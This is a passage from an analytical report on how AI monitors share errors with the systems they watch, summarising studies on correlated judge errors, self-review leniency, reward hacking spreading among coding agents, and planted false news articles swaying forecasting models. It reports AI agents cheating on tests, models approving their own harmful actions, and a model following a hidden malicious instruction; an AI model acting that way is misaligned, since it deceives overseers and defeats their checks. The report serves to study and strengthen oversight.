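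The extreme case is a group of monitors that all run on one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which ten copies of a small Llama model bet against each other. The correlation (phi) between the copies' errors was 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies were equivalent to about 1.5. Models from different families had a phi of 0.40, close to Kohli's figure although the models and the task were different. Giving each copy a role, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered phi from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy.

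Although the test was set up as a market, the models chose between true and false answers to questions about popular misconceptions rather than predicting the future. This may raise the correlation, because the models were all trained on the same myths. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters in most tests. Still, the result is directly relevant to the payment crisis, in which every vendor built on the same underlying model. If the banks' log monitors use that model too, reports from ten banks may give a regulator little more than one independent judgment about what a suspicious log looks like.

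### A forecasting result that shows less than it seems to

The highest correlation between companies' models comes from real forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise". By the formula above, three such models would count as about 1.2 independent models.

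This calculation gives a high correlation even for forecasters who have nothing in common, because they all err in the same direction on every question. If the event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it does not, every forecast above 0% is too high.

Suppose two forecasters choose their probabilities at random, without regard to each other or to the outcomes. Their errors are p₁ − o and p₂ − o. The only thing these have in common is the outcome o, so their covariance is Var(o), the variance of the outcomes. Each error has a variance of Var(o) + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of the forecasts. The correlation is therefore:

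r = Var(o) / (Var(o) + Var(p))

If 35% of the events happen, Var(o) is 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.2275. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, Var(p) is 0.04. The correlation is then 0.85, so two people guessing at random would seem more alike than the models did. Spiro found a correlation of 0.78 after removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, but removing them does not address the problem. Spiro also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures come from the same calculation on yes-or-no questions.

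None of this proves that the models are independent. A better test would measure the correlation between forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. Within each group, the calculation subtracts the same number from every forecast, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Random guessers would then show zero correlation.

Spiro's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the models' forecasts differ. Two models' errors on a question differ by the same amount as their forecasts, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Calculated from the models' accuracy, bias and correlations, this difference has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points between GPT-4o and Claude, and 29 between Gemini and either of them. Models that disagree this much are not equivalent to a single forecaster, though they may still share some biases.

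The résumé test by Kim and colleagues has the same weakness, because they subtracted one human rating from every model's rating before correlating the results. Their multiple-choice findings do not depend on such a subtraction. Kohli's result also holds, because Kohli repeated the calculation separately for each correct label, and the nine judges were still worth only 1.9 to 2.4 votes.

Looking only at misses avoids the problem in the same way, and misses matter most in a crisis. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) falsified true statements from a fact-checking dataset by changing a number or a name. Three small models from different companies then judged each statement without access to sources. The correlation (phi) between their misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. Among false statements that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9%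 of those with changed numbers and 3.1% of those with changed names. These rates are 3 and 18 times what independent judges would produce.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Some answers are marked wrong only because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models answered "incorrectly", and attributes some of the models' agreement to flaws in the test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in every one, including wrong reference solutions and ambiguous questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), reviewers checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

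Faulty labels could also explain part of why accurate models agree more on their errors. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only on questions with faulty labels, so their "errors" would overlap completely. Experts can measure this effect by rechecking the questions that every model failed and then recalculating phi. Faulty labels probably do not explain most of Kohli's result, because the judges were worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed on the label.

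Some cases may be hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of programmers. Researchers can test for this by comparing cases of similar difficulty. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty, and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But this measure cannot identify cases that are easy for people and hard for every model. Those blind spots should worry a regulator most, because people would have caught them.

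Shared training data is a more likely source of such blind spots, since every major developer trains its models on much of the public internet. The cleanest test would be to train otherwise identical models on separate data, but this would be very expensive. A cheaper test is to give the models the information they may lack and check whether the shared errors disappear. When Zhou and Lin gave their judges a trusted reference for each statement, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any of the detectable false statements.

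That was an easy task, because each reference directly contradicted the altered number or name. A harder test used 190 false scientific claims and the abstracts of the relevant papers. With the abstracts, unanimous misses fell from ten to zero, but the individual judges' misses were still correlated (phi = 0.11). Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the overlap.

Models may also make similar mistakes because developers train them in similar ways. Begin and colleagues tested one common step, preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better-rated one. This step raised phi between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. Because these comparisons are between copies of the same model, they show that preference training makes a model repeat its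 own mistakes more consistently. Testing whether it also makes different companies' models more alike would require the same before-and-after comparison across companies.

The remedy depends on the cause of the correlation. Better answer keys would change the measured correlation without improving any monitor. If the models lack the same information, an operator can supply it. If the cause is similar training, an operator who buys finished models can do little except look for one trained differently.

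### Shared weaknesses in the newest models

Most of these measurements used models that were already old by late 2026, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Google on 24 November 2026, tested whether the newest models could reliably do easy things. It covered 18 models from leading developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and 544 short tasks that most people can do. One task was to count the coffee mugs in a picture that had no steam rising from them. Another was to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from more than one company failed both tasks.

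The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also grouped the tasks into families of four close variants and measured how often a model got every variant right on all four tries. The top five averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text.

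The companies' models therefore still share a weakness in vision. This matters more for a monitor that reads screenshots, charts or video than for one that reads logs or complaints. The exam probably overstates how common such failures are, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once. The headline scores also do not show whether the newest models fail on the same tasks, which phi would measure.

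When given four tries, the top five models scored 100%, so they could do the tasks, but not consistently. Running the same monitor again can catch inconsistent failures, but it will not help with cases the model gets wrong every time.

Other recent tests found larger gaps. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people had answered correctly. Even with three tries per question, the best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6%. All eight models did worst on questions that involved locating and counting objects. The researchers had removed questions that models answered easily, so the scores are a poor guide to everyday performance, but this screening does not explain why every model was weakest in the same category.

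*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 25 AI models on questions that required inferences about a scene, such as why a person stops running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, and the best model answered 53.6% correctly. The researchers sorted the models' failures into eleven causes. On questions that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same cause. Some of this overlap comes from the questions themselves, since there are only a few ways to misjudge whether a car fits a parking space. But the models came from eight vendors, so switching vendors would often not have avoided the mistake.

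### What a second monitor still adds

A second monitor can still be worth having even if its misses are correlated with the first's. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of crises and an official investigates if either raises the alarm. The official misses a crisis only if both monitors do. Rearranging the formula for φ gives the probability of this as p² + φp(1 − p), where p is now each monitor's miss rate and φ is the correlation between their misses.

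| Phi between the two monitors | Effective number | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 1.2 | 7.3% | 0.7% |

When the correlation between two monitors' misses (phi) is 0.39, the second monitor catches more than half of the crises the first one misses. Even at 0.70, the level for copies of a single small model, it catches more than a quarter. Adding a second monitor may therefore be well worthwhile if it costs little compared with the damage a crisis would cause. But an official may treat the two monitors as independent and underestimate the chance that both miss a crisis. If each monitor misses 1% of crises, a phi of 0.39 makes a double miss about 40 times as likely as it would be if the misses were independent.

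The benefit of using several monitors depends on how the operator combines their reports. In the experiment by Zhou and Lin, a majority vote of the three judges accepted 42.7% of the statements with changed numbers. Treating a single objection as an alarm cut this to 20.1%. For changed names, misses fell from 11.9% to 3.5%. But false alarms also increased. The share of true statements that the panel rejected rose from 42% to 73% in the numbers group and from 36% to 61% in the names group. Few operators could handle that many false alarms unless each alarm led only to a quick check.

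Giving the judges trusted references worked much better than counting their votes differently. When the same three judges read a reference for every statement, they accepted all the true statements in both groups and none of the false ones. But someone has to find the references first, which in the payment crisis would mean getting records from the landlords' banks. Zhou and Lin also tried using a simple keyword search to find references for scientific claims, but the search often failed to find the right evidence. Misses still fell from 21% to about 2%, but the panel rejected roughly 70% of the true claims, up from 40%.

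## When the monitor shares the failures of the system it watches

A monitor is useful only if it is right when the watched system is wrong. If both tend to make the same mistakes, the monitor is least reliable on the cases that matter. In the payment crisis, a log monitor built on the same model as the agents may pick the same wrong account and mark the payment as correct. Its overall accuracy would still look excellent because it would be right about millions of ordinary payments.

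### How often both systems fail

A watched system and its monitor usually have different error rates. If the watched system is wrong on a share P(A) of cases and the monitor on a share P(B), and phi (φ) is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both fail) = P(A)P(B) + φ√(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B)))

Suppose the watched system is wrong on 5% of cases, the monitor misjudges 10%, and the correlation between their errors (phi) is 0.4, close to the average Kohli measured between AI judges. If their errors were independent, both would fail on 0.5% of cases. The correlation adds 0.4 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 2.6 percentage points, so both fail on about 3.1% of cases. The monitor therefore misses about 62% of the watched system's failures (3.1% out of 5%), while an independent monitor with the same error rate would miss 10%.

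The monitor's other errors are false alarms about correct work, which occur in 6.9% of cases. An operator who tested it only on correct work would find it right about 93% of the time and learn nothing about its misses.

The table shows the share of failures that a monitor misses when the watched system is wrong on 5% of cases.

| Phi | Monitor wrong on 10% of cases | Monitor wrong on 5% of cases |
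|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 62% |

In the worked example, halving phi helps slightly more than halving the monitor's error rate. Phi cannot rise above about 0.69 in the middle column, because at that value the monitor misses every failure.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applied the same formula to 15 models that anyone can download. Pairs of models judged whether the same short claims were true. The researchers read the verdicts from the models' text and, using simple classifiers called probes, from their internal activity. With probes, the other model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors, so about 60% went unnoticed, much as in the worked example. Neither model was checking the other's work, and the researchers suspect that errors may be more correlated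 when one model checks another.

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that model family is a poor basis for choosing a monitor. That conclusion depends on how often the models err. Their probes were wrong on about a fifth of the false claims, so even independent errors would often have coincided. Errors are rarer in the worked example, where the correlation accounts for 2.6 of the 3.1 percentage points. Diversity therefore matters more for accurate systems than these results suggest.

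To use the formula, an operator has to know the right answers, and most operators don't. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and the operator can detect it without knowing which claim is true. On three of the datasets, this check found between 30% and 78% of the errors that the models' text answers shared, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. The check cannot find an error that both models make consistently. For example, a payment monitor that consistently misidentifies the stranger as the landlord will reject the opposite claim and pass the check.

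### AI judges and the models that resemble them

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Measuring resemblance by how often two models agree exaggerates how similar accurate models are, because two models that are each right on a random 90% of questions will both be right on 81% of them by chance. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this, but it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores confidence, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts the same as one that is 99% sure.

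Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), addresses all three problems:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each chose at random according to its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, if two models each give the right option an average probability of 70% on four-option questions, by chance they would agree on the right option 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and on the same wrong option 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), or 52% in all. If they actually agree 70% of the time, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38.

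The calculation assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly. If every question had one tempting wrong option that attracted all the errors, two unrelated models would agree 58% of the time and CAPA would be about 0.13 instead of zero. Questions that are hard for every model also raise CAPA. CAPA therefore measures how similarly two models behave, and only part of that similarity comes from shared design or training.

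The experiment used nine judges and 39 models. Each model answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The judges decided whether the free-form answers were right without seeing a reference answer. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure accuracy and similarity. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple choice (51% against 41%).

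Across all the pairs, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation came from accuracy, because capable judges resemble capable models and capable models deserve high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was 0.35 to 0.45 for the four largest judges and 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller ones.

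This may not be favouritism, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer as the model will approve it. But the experiment compared average scores, so it does not show how many errors each judge missed. Goel and colleagues also point out that they have not established causation. Doing so would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came closer to counting the errors a judge lets through. They measured how often 18 models failed the same questions, giving extra weight to easy questions and adjusting for difficulty using the results of the other models. Three judges, including GPT-5, then marked the models' answers to a separate set of questions. The more failures a judge and a model shared, the less trustworthy the judge's approvals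 of that model tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.51). The correlation was 0.44 on a set of mathematics problems.

This result depends heavily on the extra weight given to easy questions. Without it, the two correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.03. Easy questions get more weight because a joint failure on one is better evidence of a shared blind spot than a joint failure on a hard question. Still, a regulator should not rely on the exact figures. A weak model's approved answers are also more likely to be wrong under any judge, which may explain part of the link.

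### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues also studied how similarity changes with ability by sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA, their measure of similarity, rose with accuracy on both question sets. Difficulty seemed to explain little of the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture did not seem to remove it.

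If the trend holds, people will depend more on AI monitors just as the monitors' errors become more like those of the systems they watch. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on other leaderboards, though faulty answer keys may explain part of it.

Later evidence is consistent with the trend but does not settle it. Kuai and colleagues found links among some of the strongest models of early 2026, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not test whether the links strengthen with ability. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) also controlled for ability rather than studying it.

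How well a monitor works may depend on how much more capable it is than the system it watches. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model revised its answers with and without a user's feedback, and a judge had to pick the version that used the feedback. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, did the revising, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro picked correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for Qwen3-8B judging its own work. When the more capable Gemini 3 Flash did the revising, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 54.6% of the time, which is close to chance and almost the same as Flash judging itself. The test assumes that feedback always improves an answer, which may not be true. But the results suggest that a stronger monitor helps mainly when it is much stronger than the watched system, and no such monitor is available for the most capable models.

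### The same model, the same cloud and the same update

A monitor and the system it watches can also fail together because they depend on the same equipment or supplier. The most obvious shared part is the base model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports a correlation of nearly 1 between the errors of repeated runs of one model, on a scale that differs somewhat from phi. Errors from different models were still substantially and positively correlated. The correlation could also differ between items that deserved approval and items that did not, so an operator who estimates it from good work may get the wrong figure for bad work.

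Two vendors may sell the same base model under different product names. To find out, a bank would have to ask each vendor which model it uses, and ask again whenever either one changed suppliers.

Cloud providers are another shared dependency. On 12 June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud disrupted services at many companies. According to Google's incident report, its first public notice came about an hour late because the outage had also taken down the status page. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud too and lost it, so they had no signal that anything was wrong.

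A faulty update to monitoring software can do similar damage. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update to its software that watches computers for attacks, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. Neither incident involved AI monitors, but they run on the same kinds of infrastructure.

An outage is easy to notice if someone has planned for it. The monitor can send a short message every minute to confirm that it is running, and the operator can treat a missing message as an alarm. These messages would not reveal a subtle flaw introduced by a model update. In the payment crisis, such an update could explain why agents at every bank went wrong on the same day. A log monitor on the same model would receive the update too, and it would keep running and reporting that all was well. A bank could keep its monitor on the previous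 version for a week or two after each update. The monitor would go without any improvements during that time, but it would not acquire a new flaw at the same time as the agents.

### A model reviewing its own work

Many coding agents review the software they write before anyone uses it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more lenient when they review their own work. They asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as changes to a program or emails that leaked confidential documents, and they varied where the action appeared in the conversation.

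In the baseline, the model saw the action in a new conversation, supplied by a user. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and the rating in a single response. The researchers say a model has self-attribution bias if it rates the same action more favourably in either of the last two versions than in the baseline.

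For changes to a program, the researchers could compare the ratings with the results of software tests. They measured how often a change that passed the tests got a higher rating than one that failed. This happened 99% of the time in the baseline, 92% when the change appeared in the model's previous turn, and 89% when the model wrote and rated the change in the same turn. The drop came mostly from inflated ratings for changes that failed the tests.

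In one test, a model followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code and produced a code change with a security hole. The model was five times as likely to approve the change when the conversation presented it as the model's own. When reviewing leaked documents, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but at 0 after apparently leaking them itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving one of the models more room to reason made no consistent difference.

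Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect on its ratings. The averages usually differed by no more than half a point, whoever the instructions named as the author. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. A model's leniency towards its own developer, or towards a finding with damaging consequences, is a separate problem.

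Ordinary tests often miss this effect because they use fixed examples. A developer typically collects good and bad actions from other models or from people, inserts them into the conversation and checks whether the monitor can tell them apart. When Khullar and colleagues did this with changes that another model had written, the ratings were right for 99% of pairs, even in the two self-review formats. A developer would conclude that self-review works and set the alarm threshold based on those ratings. In use, the model's own bad changes would get higher ratings than the stored examples, and more of them would pass. A valid test has to have the model rate actions it has just taken itself.

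The tasks were short, and the researchers had to construct most of the harmful situations, so the size of the effect in long, realistic jobs is unknown. The effect also did not appear for every model in every setting.

Self-preference is a related bias in which a model favours its own output over someone else's. It is harder to interpret, because a strong model may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. A fair test would include human work that is better than the model's, which should still be available even for the strongest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. A model that still preferred its own version in such a test would be biased, but the bias might be towards AI writing in general, in which case a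 monitor from another company might share it.

Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater ability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Objective marking criteria do not remove it either, according to research summarised in *Three Ceilings* (2026), and using several judges reduces it only partly.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

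A monitor's mistake can also cause further failures in the systems it watches. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents to report a faulty test and forbade tricks to get round it, such as code that recognises the test and returns the answer needed to pass. Passing a check by exploiting its flaws is known as reward hacking.

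In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of each member's code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among these, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The automatic check was the monitor, and mistakenly accepting one cheat encouraged many more. The behaviour depended on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

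The results show that failures can cluster among watched systems, and that an operator who tests agents one at a time may badly underestimate how often they fail together. The agents that copied one another were workers, so the results do not show that cheating spreads to monitors.

Vaid also tried an AI reviewer in place of the automatic check. The reviewer ran on the same OpenAI model as the workers, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. A model can evidently recognise a failure that it would often commit itself. This was a fairly easy case, because the rule was explicit and the evidence was in the code. Vaid did not test whether a reviewer becomes more lenient after reading a record full of accepted cheats. Catching the cheats did not stop the cheating, since 59 of 172 workers still cheated after seeing a cheat that the reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected.

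### What a fresh context and a narrower task can fix

Some shared failures come from the conversation rather than the model, and these are easy to fix. Khullar and colleagues found that moving an action into a new conversation largely avoids self-attribution bias. But developers have reasons to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation instead, since this is simpler to build and can reuse the agent's earlier computation. Vaid's experiments also suggest that a new conversation helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

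A fresh context does not help if the model would make the same mistake in any conversation. If the agent chose the stranger's account because two tenants have similar names, a new copy of the model may confuse them too. Asking a narrower question can help. In *You've got it*, the blogger henryaj compares AI review with safety devices such as the system that pulls a fighter jet out of a dive when the pilot has blacked out. That system watches for one danger and works differently from the pilot, though it does not fly better. In henryaj's view, one Claude model reviewing another has no such advantage, because both judge work by the same standards. A payment monitor could gain some of that advantage by checking only whether the account number matches the one on the signed lease, but it would then miss every other kind of error.

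Using a different type of model as the monitor does not always prevent shared failures. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when their instructions included warnings about its known weaknesses. Both types of judge may have learned the same tendencies in training, or the marking rules may have left out conventions that the human raters knew. The data could not separate these causes. If the rules caused the errors, every monitor that uses them will make the same errors until someone rewrites them.

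An operator can also try to measure how different two models are before pairing them. Tieman and Markou used a file-compression program to compare 38 models' replies to ordinary chat prompts. If two models' replies compress much better together than apart, the models probably produce text in similar ways. On ten sets of test questions, pairs that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often, though the link was modest (a correlation of about −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning). Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than other groups of similar ability. The method needs no answer key, so a bank could use it to compare its payment agent with several candidate monitors.

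A diverse panel still needs accurate judges, though. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that shared many failures with the model under review or with the other judges. This raised the panel's accuracy from 84.7% under a simple majority vote to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by their accuracy alone raised it to 88.1%.

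## False and planted reports in the sources monitors read

Two AI monitors that run on unrelated models can still make the same mistake if they read the same false article, because their evidence is not independent. Using different publications does not guarantee independent evidence, since five newspapers that rewrite one press release amount to one source.

False information can reach a monitor in three ways. In feed poisoning, an attacker places false material in the stream of news, posts, logs or records that the monitor reads. An attacker can also plant text where developers will collect it as training data, so that the model learns a falsehood before it reads any news. A crisis can also generate false reports without an attacker. In the payment crisis, the banks' press officers check the agents' logs, which wrongly show every payment as completed, and tell reporters that all is well.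 Dozens of websites use AI tools to rewrite the story. A news monitor then finds dozens of reassuring articles, all based on the same logs.

### One false article in front of the model

The best measurements of feed poisoning come from forecasting, where forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied an attacker who knows the question and can only publish an article. They used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 questions about sports, politics and economic releases, mostly from prediction markets. For each question, they chose a direction in advance and had a language model write a news report of an invented event that favoured that direction. The reports contained no instructions to the forecasting model and no forecasts.

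In the first test, Zhang and Stadie made the forecasting model read the false article, which they placed above four genuine passages. They then counted how many forecasts that had originally contradicted the article switched to agree with it. On the stock questions, 82% switched across Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash, compared with 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 97% for Grok 4.20. On the other questions, 74% switched across four of the five models. Some stock forecasts are so close to zero that they change direction by chance, but this happened in only 17% of cases when Zhang and Stadie reran the same system.

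Because any new article might change a forecast, the researchers also tested genuine articles in the same position. A genuine article changed the decision in 22% of stock forecasts, compared with 64% for a false one, so most of the false article's effect came from the invented event.

The models could not reliably tell invented news from real news, because both described events dated after the models' training had ended. Shown one passage at a time, four models flagged 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages. But when told that exactly one of five passages was false, they picked the right one 94% of the time. Real operators cannot give that hint, because they don't know how many false articles are in the feed.

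Contradictory reports did not make the models cautious either. When the models read two false articles that argued for opposite directions, 31% of their forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% when they read neither. In their written explanations, 83% mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction. Early reports of a crisis often contradict each other, and a monitor that behaved this way would give a firm answer based on whichever report it weighed more heavily.

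### When the system does its own searching

A false article has no effect if the monitor never finds it. In a second test, Zhang and Stadie added each article to an archive of genuine news and let the systems search as they normally would. Of five simple systems, four found the false article in 2% to 4% of runs and one found it in 15%.

Two more elaborate systems found the false article far more often. The AIA Forecaster sends out ten agents that each run several searches, and xAI's Grok system makes eight separate forecasts. On a set of 60 stock questions, they found the article in 88% and 90% of runs. Thorough searching usually improves forecasts, but it also makes the forecaster more likely to find whatever an attacker has published.

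The table shows how many opposing forecasts switched to the article's side when each system did its own searching.

| Questions | Simple system | AIA Forecaster | Grok system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 33% | 33% | 41% |
| Sports | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Politics | 31% | 63% | 74% |
| Economic releases | 30% | 46% | 57% |

These figures are lower than in the forced-reading test. Chance explains much of the switching in the stock row, since about 20% of the simple system's opposing stock forecasts switched even when it had not found the article. The politics row is stronger evidence, since only about 5% of the simple system's forecasts on non-stock questions switched without the article.

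Zhang and Stadie rebuilt both elaborate systems from published descriptions and gave them archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 short passages. A false article is easier to find there than on the open web, so 90% may be too high for the real products. But in *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), forecasters searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles, and their searches still returned 84% of the planted ones. Both teams added the false articles directly to their archives, whereas a real attacker would first have to get a search engine or news service to pick them up.

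The AIA Forecaster also has a supervisor, a model that reads the ten agents' forecasts and can replace their average. In 29% of the runs with a forced false article, the supervisor wrote that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. However, the system uses the supervisor's forecast only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor overrode the agents in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the false article's claim. The operator of a similar monitor could at least pass such warnings from the supervisor on to the official who reads the report.

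### How a poisoned monitor can keep a good score

The false articles barely changed average accuracy. On the stock questions, forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the article and 52% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. These effects cancelled out because the attacker was guessing and was right about half the time.

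Someone who wants to hide a crisis knows the truth, so the reports they plant always support the wrong conclusion. For example, a bank's manager who knows that the agents are misdirecting payments might plant reassuring articles. The fall to 15% is then the better guide, although it comes from stock forecasts, where the models were barely better than chance to begin with.

Lu and Zhang tested false articles on three forecasting systems built on small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. They tested articles that argued for "no" separately. One false article per question moved 56% of the forecasts that disagreed with it across the 50% line, and five moved about 70%. When a system ran twice without any false articles, 12% of forecasts crossed the line by chance. On one question, which resolved as "no", five false articles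 raised the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company Tether would be insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

As a placebo, Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles on the same topic instead of the false ones. These raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points, because small models tend to treat any coverage of an event as a sign that it will happen. The table shows how far five false articles moved two of the systems' forecasts in the intended direction, with and without this placebo effect. The cautious system had instructions to discount speculation and reports from a single source.

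| System | Articles argue for | Shift in percentage points | Shift without the placebo effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 21.5 | 17.9 |
| Standard | No | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Cautious | Yes | 29.0 | 22.1 |
| Cautious | No | 7.7 | 14.7 |

Lu and Zhang call the shifts towards "yes" and "no" nearly symmetric once the placebo effect is removed, but the average shift towards "no" was still a quarter to a third smaller. An attacker would also get only the smaller shift in the third column, because articles that deny a crisis add to the coverage of it. With these models, suppressing a warning was therefore harder than creating a false one, but the "no" articles still pushed 62% to 65% of the forecasts that had been above 50% to below it, compared with 17% to 24% for balanced articles.

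The "no" articles even improved the systems' scores. Lu and Zhang used the Brier score, for which lower is better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The standard system's score improved from 0.250 to 0.217, and the cautious system's from 0.184 to 0.177. Only 15% of the events happened, so pushing a forecast towards "no" usually moved it closer to the outcome.

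Reassuring articles could also improve a crisis monitor's overall score while making its forecasts worse for the crises that occur. Suppose a monitor gives each of 20 possible crises a 40% chance, and three of them occur. Its average squared error is (3 × 0.36 + 17 × 0.16) / 20, or 0.19. If reassuring articles lower every forecast to 30%, the average falls to (3 × 0.49 + 17 × 0.09) / 20, or 0.15, even though the error for each of the three real crises rises from 0.36 to 0.49. Operators should therefore calculate separate scores for the crises that occurred and those that did not.

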